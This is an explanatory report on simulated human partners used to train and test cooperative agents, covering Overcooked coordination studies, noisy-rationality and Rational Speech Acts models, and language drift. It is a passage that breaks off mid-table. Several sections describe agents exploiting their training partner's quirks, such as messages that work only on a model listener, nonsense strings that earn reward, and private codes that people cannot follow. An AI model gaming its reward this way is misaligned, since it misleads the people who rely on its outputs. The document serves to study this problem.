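# Simulated human partners built from cognitive models for training and testing coordinating agents

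## What a simulated human partner is and why agents are trained with one

A simulated human partner is a computer program that takes a person's place in a joint task while researchers train or test an artificial agent. The agent is a program that chooses actions and will later do the task with real people, such as cooking in the same kitchen or picking out an object that someone has described. Some simulated partners are built from recordings of human behaviour. Others are cognitive models, whose parts represent supposed steps or limits of human thinking, such as memory decay or how far ahead a person plans. The work draws on the psychology of choice and on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward.

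Researchers build these partners because agents that practise only with other agents often do badly with people. A cooking game shows how.

### Two chefs in one corridor

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked to study coordination. Two chefs share a kitchen on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Each delivery earns the pair 20 points. At each step a chef moves in one of four directions, stays put, or interacts with the tile in front. Two chefs can never stand on the same tile, according to the instructions for human players in *CooT* (2025). The game has since become the standard test bed. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity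 to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, count more than 700 papers that use it to study coordination with new partners.

One of the kitchens, Coordination Ring, is a narrow loop around a central counter. The chefs have to travel between the bottom-left and top-right corners, and they can do so smoothly by both going clockwise or both going anticlockwise. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) describes the two directions as equally successful. Each works only if both chefs keep to it, so it is a convention, like driving on the left.

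An agent usually acquires its convention through self-play, which means training with copies of itself. The copies settle on one direction, the reward rises, and nothing in the training penalises an agent that cannot go the other way. Carroll and colleagues paired their self-play agents with people, who controlled the second chef. For any given part of the task, the agents usually moved in only one direction, while people had no such preference. The two often collided in the corridor and kept colliding until the person gave way.

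The failure also occurs without a human partner. In cross-play, researchers pair an agent with artificial partners it did not train with, commonly agents from other runs of the same algorithm that differ only in random starting values. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained ten agents by plain self-play in each of the five original kitchens and measured both kinds of score.

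| Kitchen | What it demands of the pair | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Moving in a tight space without collisions | 253 | 187 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Dividing work between two rooms that suit different jobs | 500 | 499 |
| Coordination Ring | Travelling round a shared loop | 287 | 41 |
| Forced Coordination | Passing items to a partner, since neither chef can finish a soup alone | 200 | 10 |
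| Counter Circuit | Handing onions across a counter instead of carrying them round | 158 | 32 |

In Coordination Ring, the average pair drops from about fourteen soups to two. Direction of travel cannot explain the whole loss. If the ten agents differed only in direction, even a five-five split would leave 20 of the 45 possible pairs in agreement, and the average could not fall much below 128 points, or about six soups. So the agents must also disagree about other things, perhaps which direction to take for each errand or who fills which pot.

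Carroll and colleagues saw self-play agents fail with people in Asymmetric Advantages, although the table shows little trouble there because the chefs work in separate rooms. Their agents used only the top pot and people used both, so an agent would wait for soup from the top pot while the person filled the bottom one. These agents were trained differently from those in the table, so the comparison is loose. Even so, agents can share a habit that people do not have, and a good cross-play score does not guarantee a good score with people.

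Self-play had worked very well in Go and other competitive games, and Carroll and colleagues use a pair of two-move games to explain why cooperation is different. In the competitive game, the agent takes the branch that guarantees it 3 points against a perfect opponent, and it gets 7 when the human opponent blunders. In the cooperative game, the agent takes the branch worth 8 points if its partner plays perfectly, but the partner blunders and both get 1, the worst result in the game. The agent benefits from an opponent's mistakes, but a partner's mistakes hurt both players, and hurt them most when the agent's plan didn't allow for them.

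Zero-shot coordination means working with a new partner without having practiced together. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) used the term more narrowly than most later writers do. They imagined designers who agree on a learning method but cannot compare the resulting agents, so the partner is always another agent built for meeting strangers. In their simplest example, two players choose among ten identical levers and earn 1 point if they pull the same one. Two copies of an agent trained by self-play earn 1 every time, while two strangers can expect 0.1. Hu and colleagues also noted that if the partner is human and one could predict accurately how people act, the problem would reduce to finding a best response, the policy that earns the highest expected joint reward with a given partner. The best response to a chef who always walks clockwise is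 to walk clockwise too, but if the chef changes direction, it is probably to watch and follow.

### The 2019 experiment

Carroll and colleagues tried this with a crude human model. They recorded pairs of workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, playing the game together on a web page. They discarded games that ended early or scored below roughly what one person could score alone. This left 12 to 17 games per kitchen, or around 18,000 time steps.

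For each kitchen they divided the games at random into two sets and trained a small neural network on each by behaviour cloning, which uses supervised learning to predict a person's next action from the current situation. Each network took 64 hand-picked features as input, among them the relative positions of the other chef and the nearest onion. They used one clone, BC, as a training partner and kept the other, H_Proxy, out of training so that it could take the place of a person in tests. The clones sometimes got stuck walking into each other, so the team made a clone act at random after three steps in the same position. When paired with themselves, most clones scored about as well as an average person in three kitchens but did much worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

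The team then compared several agents. One had trained by self-play, and another in a population of three agents that trained with one another. A third was a planning program that computed the best joint plan for both chefs and recomputed it after each move. A fourth was BC itself. The agent of interest had learned by reinforcement learning with BC as its partner. When it trained with BC from the start, in most kitchens it learned to let BC earn the points alone, so the team began with self-play and gradually replaced the agent's copies of itself with BC.

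In 400-step games with H_Proxy as the test partner, the self-play and population agents scored far below what they reached when paired with themselves, and they struggled even to match the plain clone. The agent trained with BC did better than both and came closer to the ceiling, which the team estimated by training another agent directly with H_Proxy.

Sixty people then played all five kitchens, each person with one type of agent. The BC-trained agent led in three kitchens and roughly matched the best rival in the other two. Across kitchens, the type of agent made a significant difference (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01), and the BC-trained agent beat both the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population agent (p < .01).

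This evidence is weaker than it looks from the p-values. The team excluded 41 games, including many in which people seemed to be testing the agent's limits instead of cooking. When all 41 are included, the p-value for the advantage over self-play rises to .06. Participants also played the kitchens in the same order, and a NeurIPS 2019 reviewer asked whether learning in one kitchen had carried over to the next.

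BC may also have helped by adding variety to training. Its moves are more random than a self-play partner's, so an agent that trains with it meets a wider range of situations, which might help even if BC resembled nobody. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, since the population agent and the planner should have been robust to unusual situations and failed anyway. They noted, however, that training one agent by self-play in many different kitchens could prove them wrong. Zhang and colleagues report that Jha and colleagues did this in 2025 and got effective coordination with people without a human model. Some of the 2019 gain may therefore have come from variety. A crude clone can also do harm. *Optimal Behavior Prior* (2022) used little human data and found that agents trained with simple clones did worse than self-play agents when paired with a simulated human. The 2019 study showed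 that a model of people can help, but not how good the model has to be.

### The partner as a policy

In general terms a simulated partner is a policy

h(a | s, g, θ)

which gives the probability that the partner takes action a in situation s. The letter g stands for the partner's private goal, such as fetching a dish, which the agent cannot observe. The letter θ stands for the parameters that make one partner differ from another: how often they slip, how much they remember, how quickly they move. In a clone, θ is a few thousand network weights with no individual meaning. In a cognitive model it is usually a handful of numbers, and each has a psychological reading.

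Write π for the agent's policy and J(π, h) for the total reward that the two can expect together. The agent's training problem is to find the π that maximises

E[ J(π, h(· | ·, g, θ)) ]

where the average E runs over the goals and parameters that the designer thinks likely. The solution is a best response to the whole range of partners, and Zhang and colleagues use the same objective with a distribution over partner policies. Self-play maximises J(π, π) instead: it puts the agent's own policy where h should be.

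Fixing h turns a two-player problem into a one-player problem. At each step the simulator draws the partner's action from h, combines it with the agent's action and computes the next situation, so that the partner becomes one more moving part of the kitchen. If T(s′ | s, b, a) is the probability of reaching situation s′ when the agent does b and the partner does a, the agent in effect faces

P(s′ | s, b) = Σ h(a | s, g, θ) · T(s′ | s, b, a)

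with the sum over the partner's possible actions. Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then do the training. When g or θ changes from game to game, the agent generally needs a memory as well, because it can learn about them only from what the partner has done so far. The formula also shows why a faulty h matters. As one of the NeurIPS reviewers observed, training with the wrong kind of collaborator is like training under the wrong laws of motion.

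### Noisy rationality

The simplest theory that can fill in h holds that people prefer better actions but do not always take them. Under noisy rationality, also known as Boltzmann rationality, the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value:

P(a | s) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′))

Here Q(s, a) is the reward the person can expect after taking action a, the sum runs over all available actions a′, and β is the rationality parameter. The idea goes back to R. Duncan Luce's *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959).

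Suppose a person meets the agent head-on in the ring corridor. If the person steps back, the pair will deliver three more soups; if the person pushes forward, the pair will deliver two. For a given β, the probability of stepping back depends only on this one-soup difference. With β = 0, the person steps back half the time. With β = 1, the probability is exp(3) / (exp(3) + exp(2)), or about 0.73, and with β = 3 it is about 0.95. β depends on the unit of reward, so if the designer counts points instead of soups, at 20 points each, β has to be 20 times smaller to describe the same person.

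The formula is popular largely because it needs no recordings of people once the reward is known. But when Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, used it to predict real players' moves in three Overcooked kitchens, it was no more accurate than random guessing. Agents trained with it also tended to score badly when paired with a partner cloned from human play.

Laidlaw and Dragan trace the problem to noisy rationality treating each choice as independent of earlier ones. In their example, a commuter with three routes to work takes the same longer route four days in a row. The model ignores this habit and predicts the shortest route on the fifth day, with the same confidence as before. Laidlaw and Dragan therefore applied the exponential formula to whole policies instead of single choices. Each simulated person draws one policy, with probability proportional to exp(β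 × its expected reward), and keeps it. This version, updated on a player's moves during a single game, predicted real players nearly as well as a clone did. The problem therefore came more from redrawing the imperfection at every step than from the idea of imperfect choice, and a usable h needs some parameters that stay fixed for a whole game.

### Training partner, test partner, predictor

Researchers use human models in three ways, and the 2019 study includes all of them. BC was a training partner that shaped the agent's policy and was then removed. H_Proxy was a test partner, used to score the agent without influencing it. The third use is as a predictor inside the agent. Carroll and colleagues built a planner that used BC during play to predict the other chef's next move, then searched for the best reply. The planner did well when its internal model was an exact copy of the partner, but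 it got stuck in loops when the model was BC and the partner was H_Proxy, partly because the team had made both clones deterministic to keep the search manageable. This report covers training and test partners but not predictors, which raise separate questions about search and computing time.

Training and testing call for separate models. An agent trained and tested with the same h can score well by exploiting the quirks of h, so the 2019 team split its recordings. Later researchers also used separate models. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested its agents with a clone made from held-out recordings and treated games with real players as the gold standard. Kang and colleagues used both a clone and 40 people.

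A test partner must also play well enough for its scores to be informative. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) reports that in three-player games of Hanabi, a cooperative card game, clones trained only to imitate human play scored zero 70.92% of the time. Further reinforcement learning, with a penalty for departing from human play, reduced that to 0.27%.

### Why simulate at all

Real people would be the most faithful training partners, but reinforcement learning needs far more practice than they can supply. Zhang and colleagues trained each agent for 3 billion steps, which takes a little over a day because their simulator runs about 30,000 steps a second on one graphics processor. The human games recorded in 2019 were about 1,200 steps long and, according to Laidlaw and Dragan, lasted just under three minutes. At that pace, a person would need about 125,000 hours to play 3 billion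 steps. At the $19.46 an hour that Zhang and colleagues paid their 73 test players, that would cost about $2.4 million for one agent. Even the population agents of 2019, which trained for 5 to 11 million steps, would have needed 200 to 460 hours of human play, and any change to the algorithm means starting again.

Repeatability matters more for testing. A frozen program plays the same way with every agent and doesn't change over time, so differences in scores come from the agents or from chance, and playing more games reduces the part due to chance. People, however, learn the game, get tired, and work out how to avoid a stubborn agent. To limit these effects, Kang and colleagues didn't tell players which agent they were playing with and varied the order of each person's 35 games. A designer can also set a simulated partner's memory or speed to an exact value without changing anything else,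 which isn't possible with human volunteers.

To build a cognitive partner, the designer first identifies the kind of thinking that the task requires, such as interpreting words, reasoning about what others will do, or planning towards a goal. The designer turns a theory of that thinking into h, then chooses a range of parameters wide enough to cover differences among people. If the agent and its partner will meet repeatedly, the designer also chooses a rule for how the partner adapts. The designer then considers whether a model fitted to recordings would work better. After training, the designer looks for errors that the agent has picked up from its partner, then tests whether the agents that did best in simulation still do best with people.

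## Building a partner that interprets language: the Rational Speech Acts model

Noisy rationality can describe a chef because the designer can compute the value of each move. The value of a word depends on how the other person will interpret it, so a partner that uses language also needs a theory of interpretation. The usual setting is a reference game, in which a speaker describes one of several objects and a listener must pick it out. In the Rational Speech Acts model (RSA), the speaker prefers words that would lead a simple listener to the right object, and the listener works backwards from the word to the object that such a speaker probably meant. *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (Frank and Goodman, 2012) introduced the model, and *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* (Goodman and Frank, 2016) set out its general form.

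### Three equations and three objects

Suppose a table holds a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and the speaker may say one word: "blue", "green", "square" or "circle".

The literal listener, L0, knows what the words mean and nothing else. Write ⟦w⟧(o) for 1 if word w is true of object o and 0 if it is false, and P(o) for the probability, before anyone speaks, that o is the object meant. Then

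L0(o | w) ∝ ⟦w⟧(o) · P(o)

where ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled so that they add up to 1. If the three objects are equally likely at the start, "blue" gives the blue square and the blue circle 0.5 each, while "circle" gives the blue circle 1.

The speaker, S1, applies noisy rationality to the choice of word:

S1(w | o) ∝ exp( α · [ log L0(o | w) − cost(w) ] )

Here α is the rationality parameter and cost(w) is the effort of saying the word. If cost(w) is the same for every word, the right-hand side reduces to L0(o | w) raised to the power α. With α = 1, a speaker who means the blue circle gives "circle" a weight of 1 and "blue" a weight of 0.5, so they say "circle" two-thirds of the time. A speaker who means the blue square has two equally good words and uses each half the time.

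The pragmatic listener, L1, applies Bayes' rule to that speaker:

L1(o | w) ∝ S1(w | o) · P(o)

On hearing "blue", L1 gives the blue square a weight of 1/2 and the blue circle a weight of 1/3, which scale to 0.6 and 0.4. The blue square comes out ahead because someone who meant the circle would probably have said "circle". For any α, the formula in this example is

L1(blue square | "blue") = (1 + 2^α) / (3 + 2^α)

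which gives 0.6 at α = 1, 0.89 at α = 4 and 0.998 at α = 10, and tends to 1. L0 contains no α and stays at 0.5.

Word cost can cancel the inference. If "circle" costs 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) more than the other words and α = 1, a speaker who means the circle says "blue" as often as "circle", and L1's probability falls back to 0.5. Goodman and Frank write the cost term with a plus sign, so anyone using their version has to enter costs as negative numbers.

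### How well the equations fit people

Frank and Goodman tested the model on 745 Mechanical Turk workers, each of whom saw three objects and divided 100 units of bets among the possible answers. One group bet on which word a speaker would use for a given object. A second group, whose bets supplied P(o), learned only that the speaker had used an unknown word. A third group heard a real word and bet on the object. The model's predictions correlated with the average bets at r = 0.98 for speakers and r = 0.99 for listeners (0.87 excluding predictions of 0 and 100). The researchers set α to 1 rather than tuning it to get this fit, and gave all words the same cost, according to the *Supplementary Materials for Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (2012).

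Average bets can hide large differences between people. Cognition and Culture's *Article for November*, a post about probabilistic theories of meaning, describes a game with the same structure as the example above, in which two thirds of 180 people chose the object that L1 favours. If everyone reasons like L1 and the objects are equally likely at the start, that result corresponds to an α of about 1.6. But the result would be the same if one third of people always drew the inference and the rest guessed between the two objects. In a doctoral dissertation, Mayn investigates the cognitive factors behind such differences and examines how people adjust their interpretations to a speaker's competence.

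People also vary in how many rounds of reasoning they do. Goodman and Frank report that participants in several experiments performed at chance when the solution required more rounds than L1 uses, although a later study found signs of deeper reasoning in about 15% of its participants.

### Training an agent that speaks

The listener equations become a training partner in four steps:

1. The simulator draws three objects, makes one of them the target and shows the agent which one it is.
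2. The agent draws a message w from its policy π(w | o).
3. The simulator computes L1(o | w), the probability that the listener picks the target. The reward r is this probability minus a charge for each word.
4. The training algorithm makes messages with above-average rewards more likely. REINFORCE, a standard method, moves the agent's weights in the direction (r − b) · ∇ log π(w | o), where b is the average recent reward and ∇ marks the direction that raises the probability of the message.

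The simulator could also draw an object from L1 and give a reward of 1 or 0. The average reward would be the same, but learning would be noisier. Either way, the agent learns a best response to L1 and does not imitate the noisy choices of S1.

The value of α can determine what the agent learns to say. Suppose the target is the blue square and the agent can use one or two words, with a penalty of 0.1 per word. The listener's internal speaker model, S1, still chooses among the four single words, and the listener interprets "blue square" literally.

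| Training listener | Probability of the right pick after "blue" | Net reward for "blue" | Net reward for "blue square" | What the agent learns to say | Success with a literal person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.80 | "blue square" | 1.00 |
| L1, α = 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.80 | "blue square" | 1.00 |
| L1, α = 4 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.80 | "blue square" | 1.00 |
| L1, α = 5 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.80 | "blue" | 0.50 |
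| L1, α = 10 | 0.998 | 0.90 | 0.80 | "blue" | 0.50 |

The agent trained at α = 10 succeeds almost every time in training but only half the time with a person who takes words literally. "Square" would do exactly as well as "blue" with either partner. The switch comes at an α of about 4.1, far above the 1.6 that matches the 180 people. An overall score would partly hide the fault because "circle" and "green" each fit only one object, so the literal person still picks correctly 83% of the time over all three targets.

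### Training an agent that listens

For a listening agent, the simulator draws a target o and then a word from S1(w | o). The agent sees the objects and the word and picks an object. The training algorithm then either rewards correct picks or directly raises the probability that the agent assigns to the known target.

An agent trained to predict the target reproduces the probabilities of L1, since L1 is Bayes' rule applied to S1. But an agent rewarded for correct picks learns to choose the blue square whenever it hears "blue". With α = 1, that choice is right 60% of the time.

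Setting α too high does less harm here than it does in a speaking agent. If a person picks any true word at random, "blue" is equally likely to mean either blue object, so an agent that always picks the blue square does as well as any other. But the agent assigns its answer a probability near one when the true probability is one half, which would matter if it could ask the person which blue object they meant.

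Real speakers differ from S1 systematically as well as randomly. Goodman and Frank note that people often say more than they need to, such as "glasses and no hat" when "glasses" would do. *Efficient Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Informative Specifications* (2022) used recordings of people giving examples to a purely literal program, and found that they still chose informative ones rather than choosing at random.

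People also speak for reasons other than to inform. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, use an extended RSA speaker that balances being informative, being kind and the impression the speaker gives. Earlier researchers built this speaker to explain why people who want to be both honest and kind call a one-star cake "not amazing". Murthy and colleagues fit it to language models' answers to measure how the models balance these aims. They don't use it to train an agent, but it could replace S1 in tasks where tact matters.

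### What the designer has to decide

The equations do not specify which words exist, what they mean, or which of them the speaker considered. For a few shapes, the designer can write the lexicon as a table of ones and zeros. For photographs or long sentences, a neural network usually has to score how well a message fits an object.

The set of alternative utterances is easy to overlook, but changing it can reverse the listener's choice. Without the word "circle", a speaker who means the blue circle can only say "blue", and L1 then gives the circle twice the probability of the square at any α. If the S1 inside the listener has the word "circle" and can also say "blue square", "blue circle" and "green square" at no extra cost, L1's probability for the blue square after "blue" never exceeds two thirds, however large α is. An agent trained with that listener would learn to say "blue square" even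 at α = 10. Goodman and Frank list the choice of alternatives among the open questions about human language, so a designer can't look up the right set.

A high α can improve accuracy if both partners use it. In *Incorporating Pragmatic Reasoning Communication into Emergent Language*, Kang, Wang and de Melo (2020) let two artificial agents invent a code for describing objects, then added mutual reasoning. On about 200 hard cases, in which the two candidate objects had the same or similar colours, accuracy was 53.0% with the code alone, 54.0% with two rounds of RSA at α = 1, and 80.6% with two rounds in which each agent always chose the best option (equivalent to an infinite α). Further rounds did not improve accuracy. The result applies to agents that follow the same rule, which a person may not do.

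More rounds of reasoning have an effect similar to a higher α. In the example with α = 1, adding a speaker who plans for L1 and a listener who interprets that speaker raises the probability of the blue square from 0.6 to 0.64.

The designer also decides whether to freeze the partner while the agent trains. A frozen listener keeps words tied to their original meanings, although the agent can still find messages that work only on the model. If the listener learns along with the agent, the two may develop a new code that people do not share. This learning happens during training and is separate from how a person adapts over several rounds with the same partner.

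### When speaker and listener reason to different depths

Naszádi, Oliehoek and Monz (2024), in *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels*, tested what happens when speaker and listener carry out different numbers of rounds of reasoning. Their speakers followed the RSA equations exactly, with α = 1 and a known lexicon of six colours and five shapes. One speaker, S1, planned for a literal listener, and the other, which the paper calls S3, planned for a pragmatic listener, L2. Messages had one or two words, and S3 left out the second word more often than S1 did. With four distractors beside the target, S3 used 1.09 words on average, compared with 1.24 for S1.

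The listeners had to learn the words from pictures. In one experiment, the researchers trained a literal listener with S1 in easy games, then tested it with and without added pragmatic reasoning on harder games with five pictures.

| Listener in the test | With S1 | With the deeper speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 85.5% | 80.5% |
| Pragmatic | 85.6% | 81.2% |

Pragmatic reasoning helped with the terse speaker, but only by 0.7 points, which was statistically significant because the test included tens of thousands of games. Switching to the wordier speaker, S1, improved either listener's results by 4 to 5 points. The pragmatic listener did better with S1 even though Naszádi and colleagues had expected matched levels to work best, because it had learned the words imperfectly and S1's second word compensated for its mistakes.

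Depth of reasoning mattered more during learning. When training as well as testing included pragmatic reasoning, a listener that learned from S1 reached 84.8%, against 80.7% for a literal learner with the same teacher. With the deeper speaker as teacher, the figures were 83.2% and 79.1%. These results favour an explicit speaker as a listening agent's first teacher when the designer doesn't know how deeply people will reason, but they come only from simulated pairs with a tiny vocabulary.

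### Neural networks in the listener's role

The speakers in Naszádi and colleagues' study are true RSA models. The pragmatic listener is a hybrid that applies the RSA equations to word meanings that a neural network learned. Many other studies also use a listener's success as the reward, but their listener is a neural network without explicit alternatives, α or an internal model of a speaker.

Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*, used such a listener to explore how children might learn language from being understood. The speaker, a small language model called T5, read a passage and wrote a summary. The listener was a frozen version of T5 that other researchers had trained to answer questions. It read only the summary and answered a question about the passage. The training algorithm then updated the speaker to increase

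score = (1 − λ) · overlap(answer, correct answer) − λ · length(summary) / length(passage)

where overlap measures shared wording and λ sets the weight on brevity. In another version, the penalty depended on how improbable the listener model found the summary.

With λ = 0, the speaker earned more reward by writing longer summaries, which grew from about half the length of the passage to over 70%. A heavy length penalty produced telegraphic text without small grammatical words, because the listener hardly needed them. The researchers had earlier found that removing such words from the passages reduced its accuracy only slightly. The penalty on improbable text largely prevented the telegraphic style. No setting improved the speaker's grammar, and when the speaker had little prior training, its output soon turned into nonsense. Stöpler and colleagues ran only 240 training steps and did not test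 the summaries on people, so the study shows that a frozen network's success can change how a model writes, but not that people would understand the result better.

*Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026) later applied the same method to descriptions of pictures. The speaker is Molmo, a model that handles both images and text, and REINFORCE training rewards each word according to how well a simulated listener is following. One version of the listener also estimates where a person would be looking, but neither version is an RSA model.

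One argument for using language models as listeners is that they interpret better than they speak. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) compared models in both roles on three tasks that depend on context, and many were more accurate as listeners. But a listener that resolves vague messages more accurately than people do would mislead a speaking agent in the same way as L1 with α = 10.

### Language models as bounded pragmatic speakers

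RSA also offers a way to describe what this kind of training does to a language model. Nguyen (2023), in *Language Models are Bounded Pragmatic Speakers*, defines a speaker with two parts:

S(u | z, c) ∝ S_base(u | z, c) · L_ToM(z | u, c)

In this equation, u is an utterance, z is the intention behind it, and c is the context. The base speaker S_base proposes likely utterances, so the speaker doesn't have to search every possible sentence. L_ToM is the speaker's internal model of the listener ("ToM" stands for theory of mind), and it scores how well each proposal conveys the intention. When α = 1, S1 from the worked example is a special case in which the base speaker weights each word by exp(−cost) and the internal listener is L0.

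Nguyen shows that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots, has this form. The method trains a reward model R on people's ratings, then adjusts the language model to earn a high R without moving far from the original model S_base. If τ is the weight on staying close, the ideal result is

S(u) ∝ S_base(u) · exp( R(u) / τ )

The reward term takes the place of L_ToM. So if a speaking agent starts from a language model and trains on a simulated listener's success, with the same penalty for moving away from that model, it becomes a bounded pragmatic speaker whose internal listener is the training partner.

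Nguyen gives three reasons why such a speaker can fail: the base speaker rarely proposes the best utterance, the internal listener differs from the real one, or the search that links the base speaker and internal listener is poor. To find the cause, a developer can let a person choose among the model's own candidate sentences. If the person's choices work much better than the model's, the problem is the internal listener. Nguyen also points out that a reward model is a very incomplete listener. It scores how well an utterance conveys the intended meaning but does not show what else someone might take it to mean. L1 does, because it gives a probability for every object.

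In 2026, researchers use the RSA account mainly to diagnose language models. *CRAFT* (Nath, VanderHoeven and Krishnaswamy, 2026) extends it to three speakers who each see one side of a block structure and must tell a builder how to copy it. All four players are language models. The paper uses RSA to decide what to measure, but does not compute an RSA listener. Each speaker writes private reasoning, which stands for the base speaker, and then a public message, which should take account of what the builder has already heard. Other language models grade both. Across 15 models, stronger reasoning did not reliably lead to better building, and better messages from individual speakers did not guarantee success as a group. A speaker may describe its own side perfectly but repeat what another speaker has just told the builder, which cannot happen in Nguyen's two-player version because it has only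 one speaker.

### Trials with people

As of December 2026, no published trial appears to have paired people with an agent that had learned from an RSA partner how to use words, though three studies come close.

The nearest case used examples instead of words as messages. *Generating Pragmatic Examples to Train Neural Program Synthesizers* (Vaduguru, Fried and Pu, 2023) describes training an agent to guess a regular expression, a pattern that some strings of characters match and others do not. The speaker gives example strings and marks each as a match or a non-match. For every pattern, one neural network proposed example strings and another proposed rival patterns. The researchers then applied the S1 calculation to a table of which strings fit which patterns, picked the most informative example and trained both networks on the chosen examples.

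Eleven people then conveyed 340 patterns in total, using up to ten examples for each. The agent trained on RSA-chosen examples found the right pattern in 66% of cases, compared with 43% for the version trained only on random examples. A third version, with further training on 400 sets of examples written by people, reached 59%. The gap between 66% and 59% is close to the statistical error, so the RSA speaker's examples were about as good for training as human ones. With only eleven participants, a few unusual people could have shifted all three figures.

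*Aligning Explanations with Human Communication* (Teneggi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a speaking agent with an objective derived from RSA. The agent explains an image classifier's decisions by listing features, such as medical findings in a chest X-ray. The objective adds a measure of the explanation's truth to the probability that a listener can infer the classifier's decision from it. The listener is a neural network trained alongside the speaker. In a trial with people, these explanations helped readers work out the classifier's decisions. The study supports training speakers for a listener's understanding, but it doesn't test the RSA equations as a model of that listener.

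*Must AI Spell It Out?* (Das, Demberg and Feit, 2026) tested an RSA speaker that plans its messages and has no training phase. Each of 114 people watched 24 changing numbers for four simulated drones and clicked on values that became critical, while a voice gave alerts. The RSA speaker modelled what the person already knew from a briefing, so it could say "battery low" to someone who expected trouble with drone 3, and name the drone for someone who did not. The comparison system announced problems in full, in the order they appeared, until it ran out of speaking time.

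People understood the shortened alerts almost as reliably as the full ones. With the planner, they also detected more problems, found them sooner and reported no greater mental demand. This is good evidence that people can use what they know to fill in what a machine's message leaves out, even under time pressure. The results don't show how much this ability contributed to the improvement, because the planner also chose which problems to mention and when.

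Earlier tests of such planners used only simulated listeners, and predicted that listeners who already knew the most would benefit most. But in the trial, the people who benefited most were those whose briefing had covered fewer of the problems they would face.

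## Keeping an agent's language understandable when its listener is a model

A speaking agent that trains with a model listener earns reward when the listener picks the right object. The reward doesn't require the message to be in English or to mean what people would take it to mean. Over many updates, the agent's messages can move away from what people would say or understand, which researchers call language drift.

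A neural listener returns an answer for any string, including strings that never occurred in its training. Suppose it picks the target with probability 0.95 after "red circle" and 0.99 after "circle circle lamp", which it never saw in training. REINFORCE then moves the agent towards the nonsense string because it has the higher expected reward. An RSA listener with a small written lexicon makes this unlikely, because its literal listener rules out objects that a word does not describe.

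*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) measured the effect in a game where every message has a known correct wording. One network translated a French picture caption into English, and a second translated that English into German. The first network's reward was the log-probability that the second gave to the correct German caption, and both kept learning. The researchers scored the translations with BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a human translation and runs from 0 to 100. The German score rose from 16.3 to 24.5 while the English score fell from 27.2 to 12.4. One English message read "a old teaching black watching on the table", with the last word repeated five more times. In 15 of 35 captions where the human version had "child", one trained network wrote "punk". No training text linked the two words, but the German network had learned to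 translate "punk" as "child", so the wrong word did not lower the reward.

### Three kinds of drift

*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) distinguishes three kinds of drift. In its experiments, speakers described one of two similar cartoon scenes, and a listener had to identify the scene described.

Structural drift is a loss of grammar and fluency, as in "mike is jenny on the the tent". Lazaridou and colleagues checked for it by computing the message's probability under a language model that does not see the picture. In semantic drift, the words no longer fit the picture. For example, one speaker came to use "tree" for the ground and wrote "the tent is in the tree". Signs of semantic drift include a low probability under a captioning model that does see the picture and few words in common with human captions. In pragmatic drift, the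 message can be fluent and true, but people interpret it differently from the listener used in training. The researchers found no direct automatic measure of pragmatic drift, so they subtracted the speaker's success with people from its success with the training listener.

| How the speaker learned | Success with the listener it trained with | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only, no English data | 0.98 | 0.50 |
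| Human captions only, no reward | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Captions, then reward | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Captions, then reward with a penalty for leaving the captioning model | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Reward used only to choose among 20 captions from a frozen captioning model | 0.83 | 0.86 |

People did no better than guessing (0.50) with the code in the first row, so they understood none of it. Rewarding the captioning model for success in the game lowered its score with people by 16 points, compared with not training it on the game at all.

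In most of these rows, the three kinds of drift are mixed. To isolate the pragmatic kind, the researchers built a speaker that could only choose among captions people had written for the target scene, so every message was fluent and true. When the reward changed only the speaker's rule for choosing, success was 0.88 with the co-trained listener and 0.92 with people. When training also adjusted the networks both players used to process the pictures, success with the listener rose to 0.96 and success with people fell to 0.88. In one game, the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes. People could only guess, but the co-trained listener picked correctly. The pair may have come to use the sentence to mean a yellow hat or the darker picture.

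In the previous section, the agent trained with the α = 10 listener did much the same when it said "blue" with two blue objects on the table. That listener was frozen, so a listener that infers more than people do is enough to cause pragmatic drift, even when only the agent is learning.

### A listener that is certain about nonsense

*Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2021) traced drift to a specific fault in the listener. Each game showed three pictures of coloured shapes, one of them the target. The researchers first trained several listeners on correct captions such as "red square" and froze them. They then trained a speaker to maximise the probability that one of these listeners gave to the target, and held out other listeners for testing. The speaker wrote up to ten tokens (words or pieces of words), drawn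 either from the 15 tokens used in the captions or from the roughly 51,000 tokens of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model.

| Speaker's vocabulary | New games, training listener | New games, held-out listener | Share of tokens that belong in shape captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 tokens | 90% | 80% | 100% |
| 51,000 tokens | 94% | 36% | 1% |

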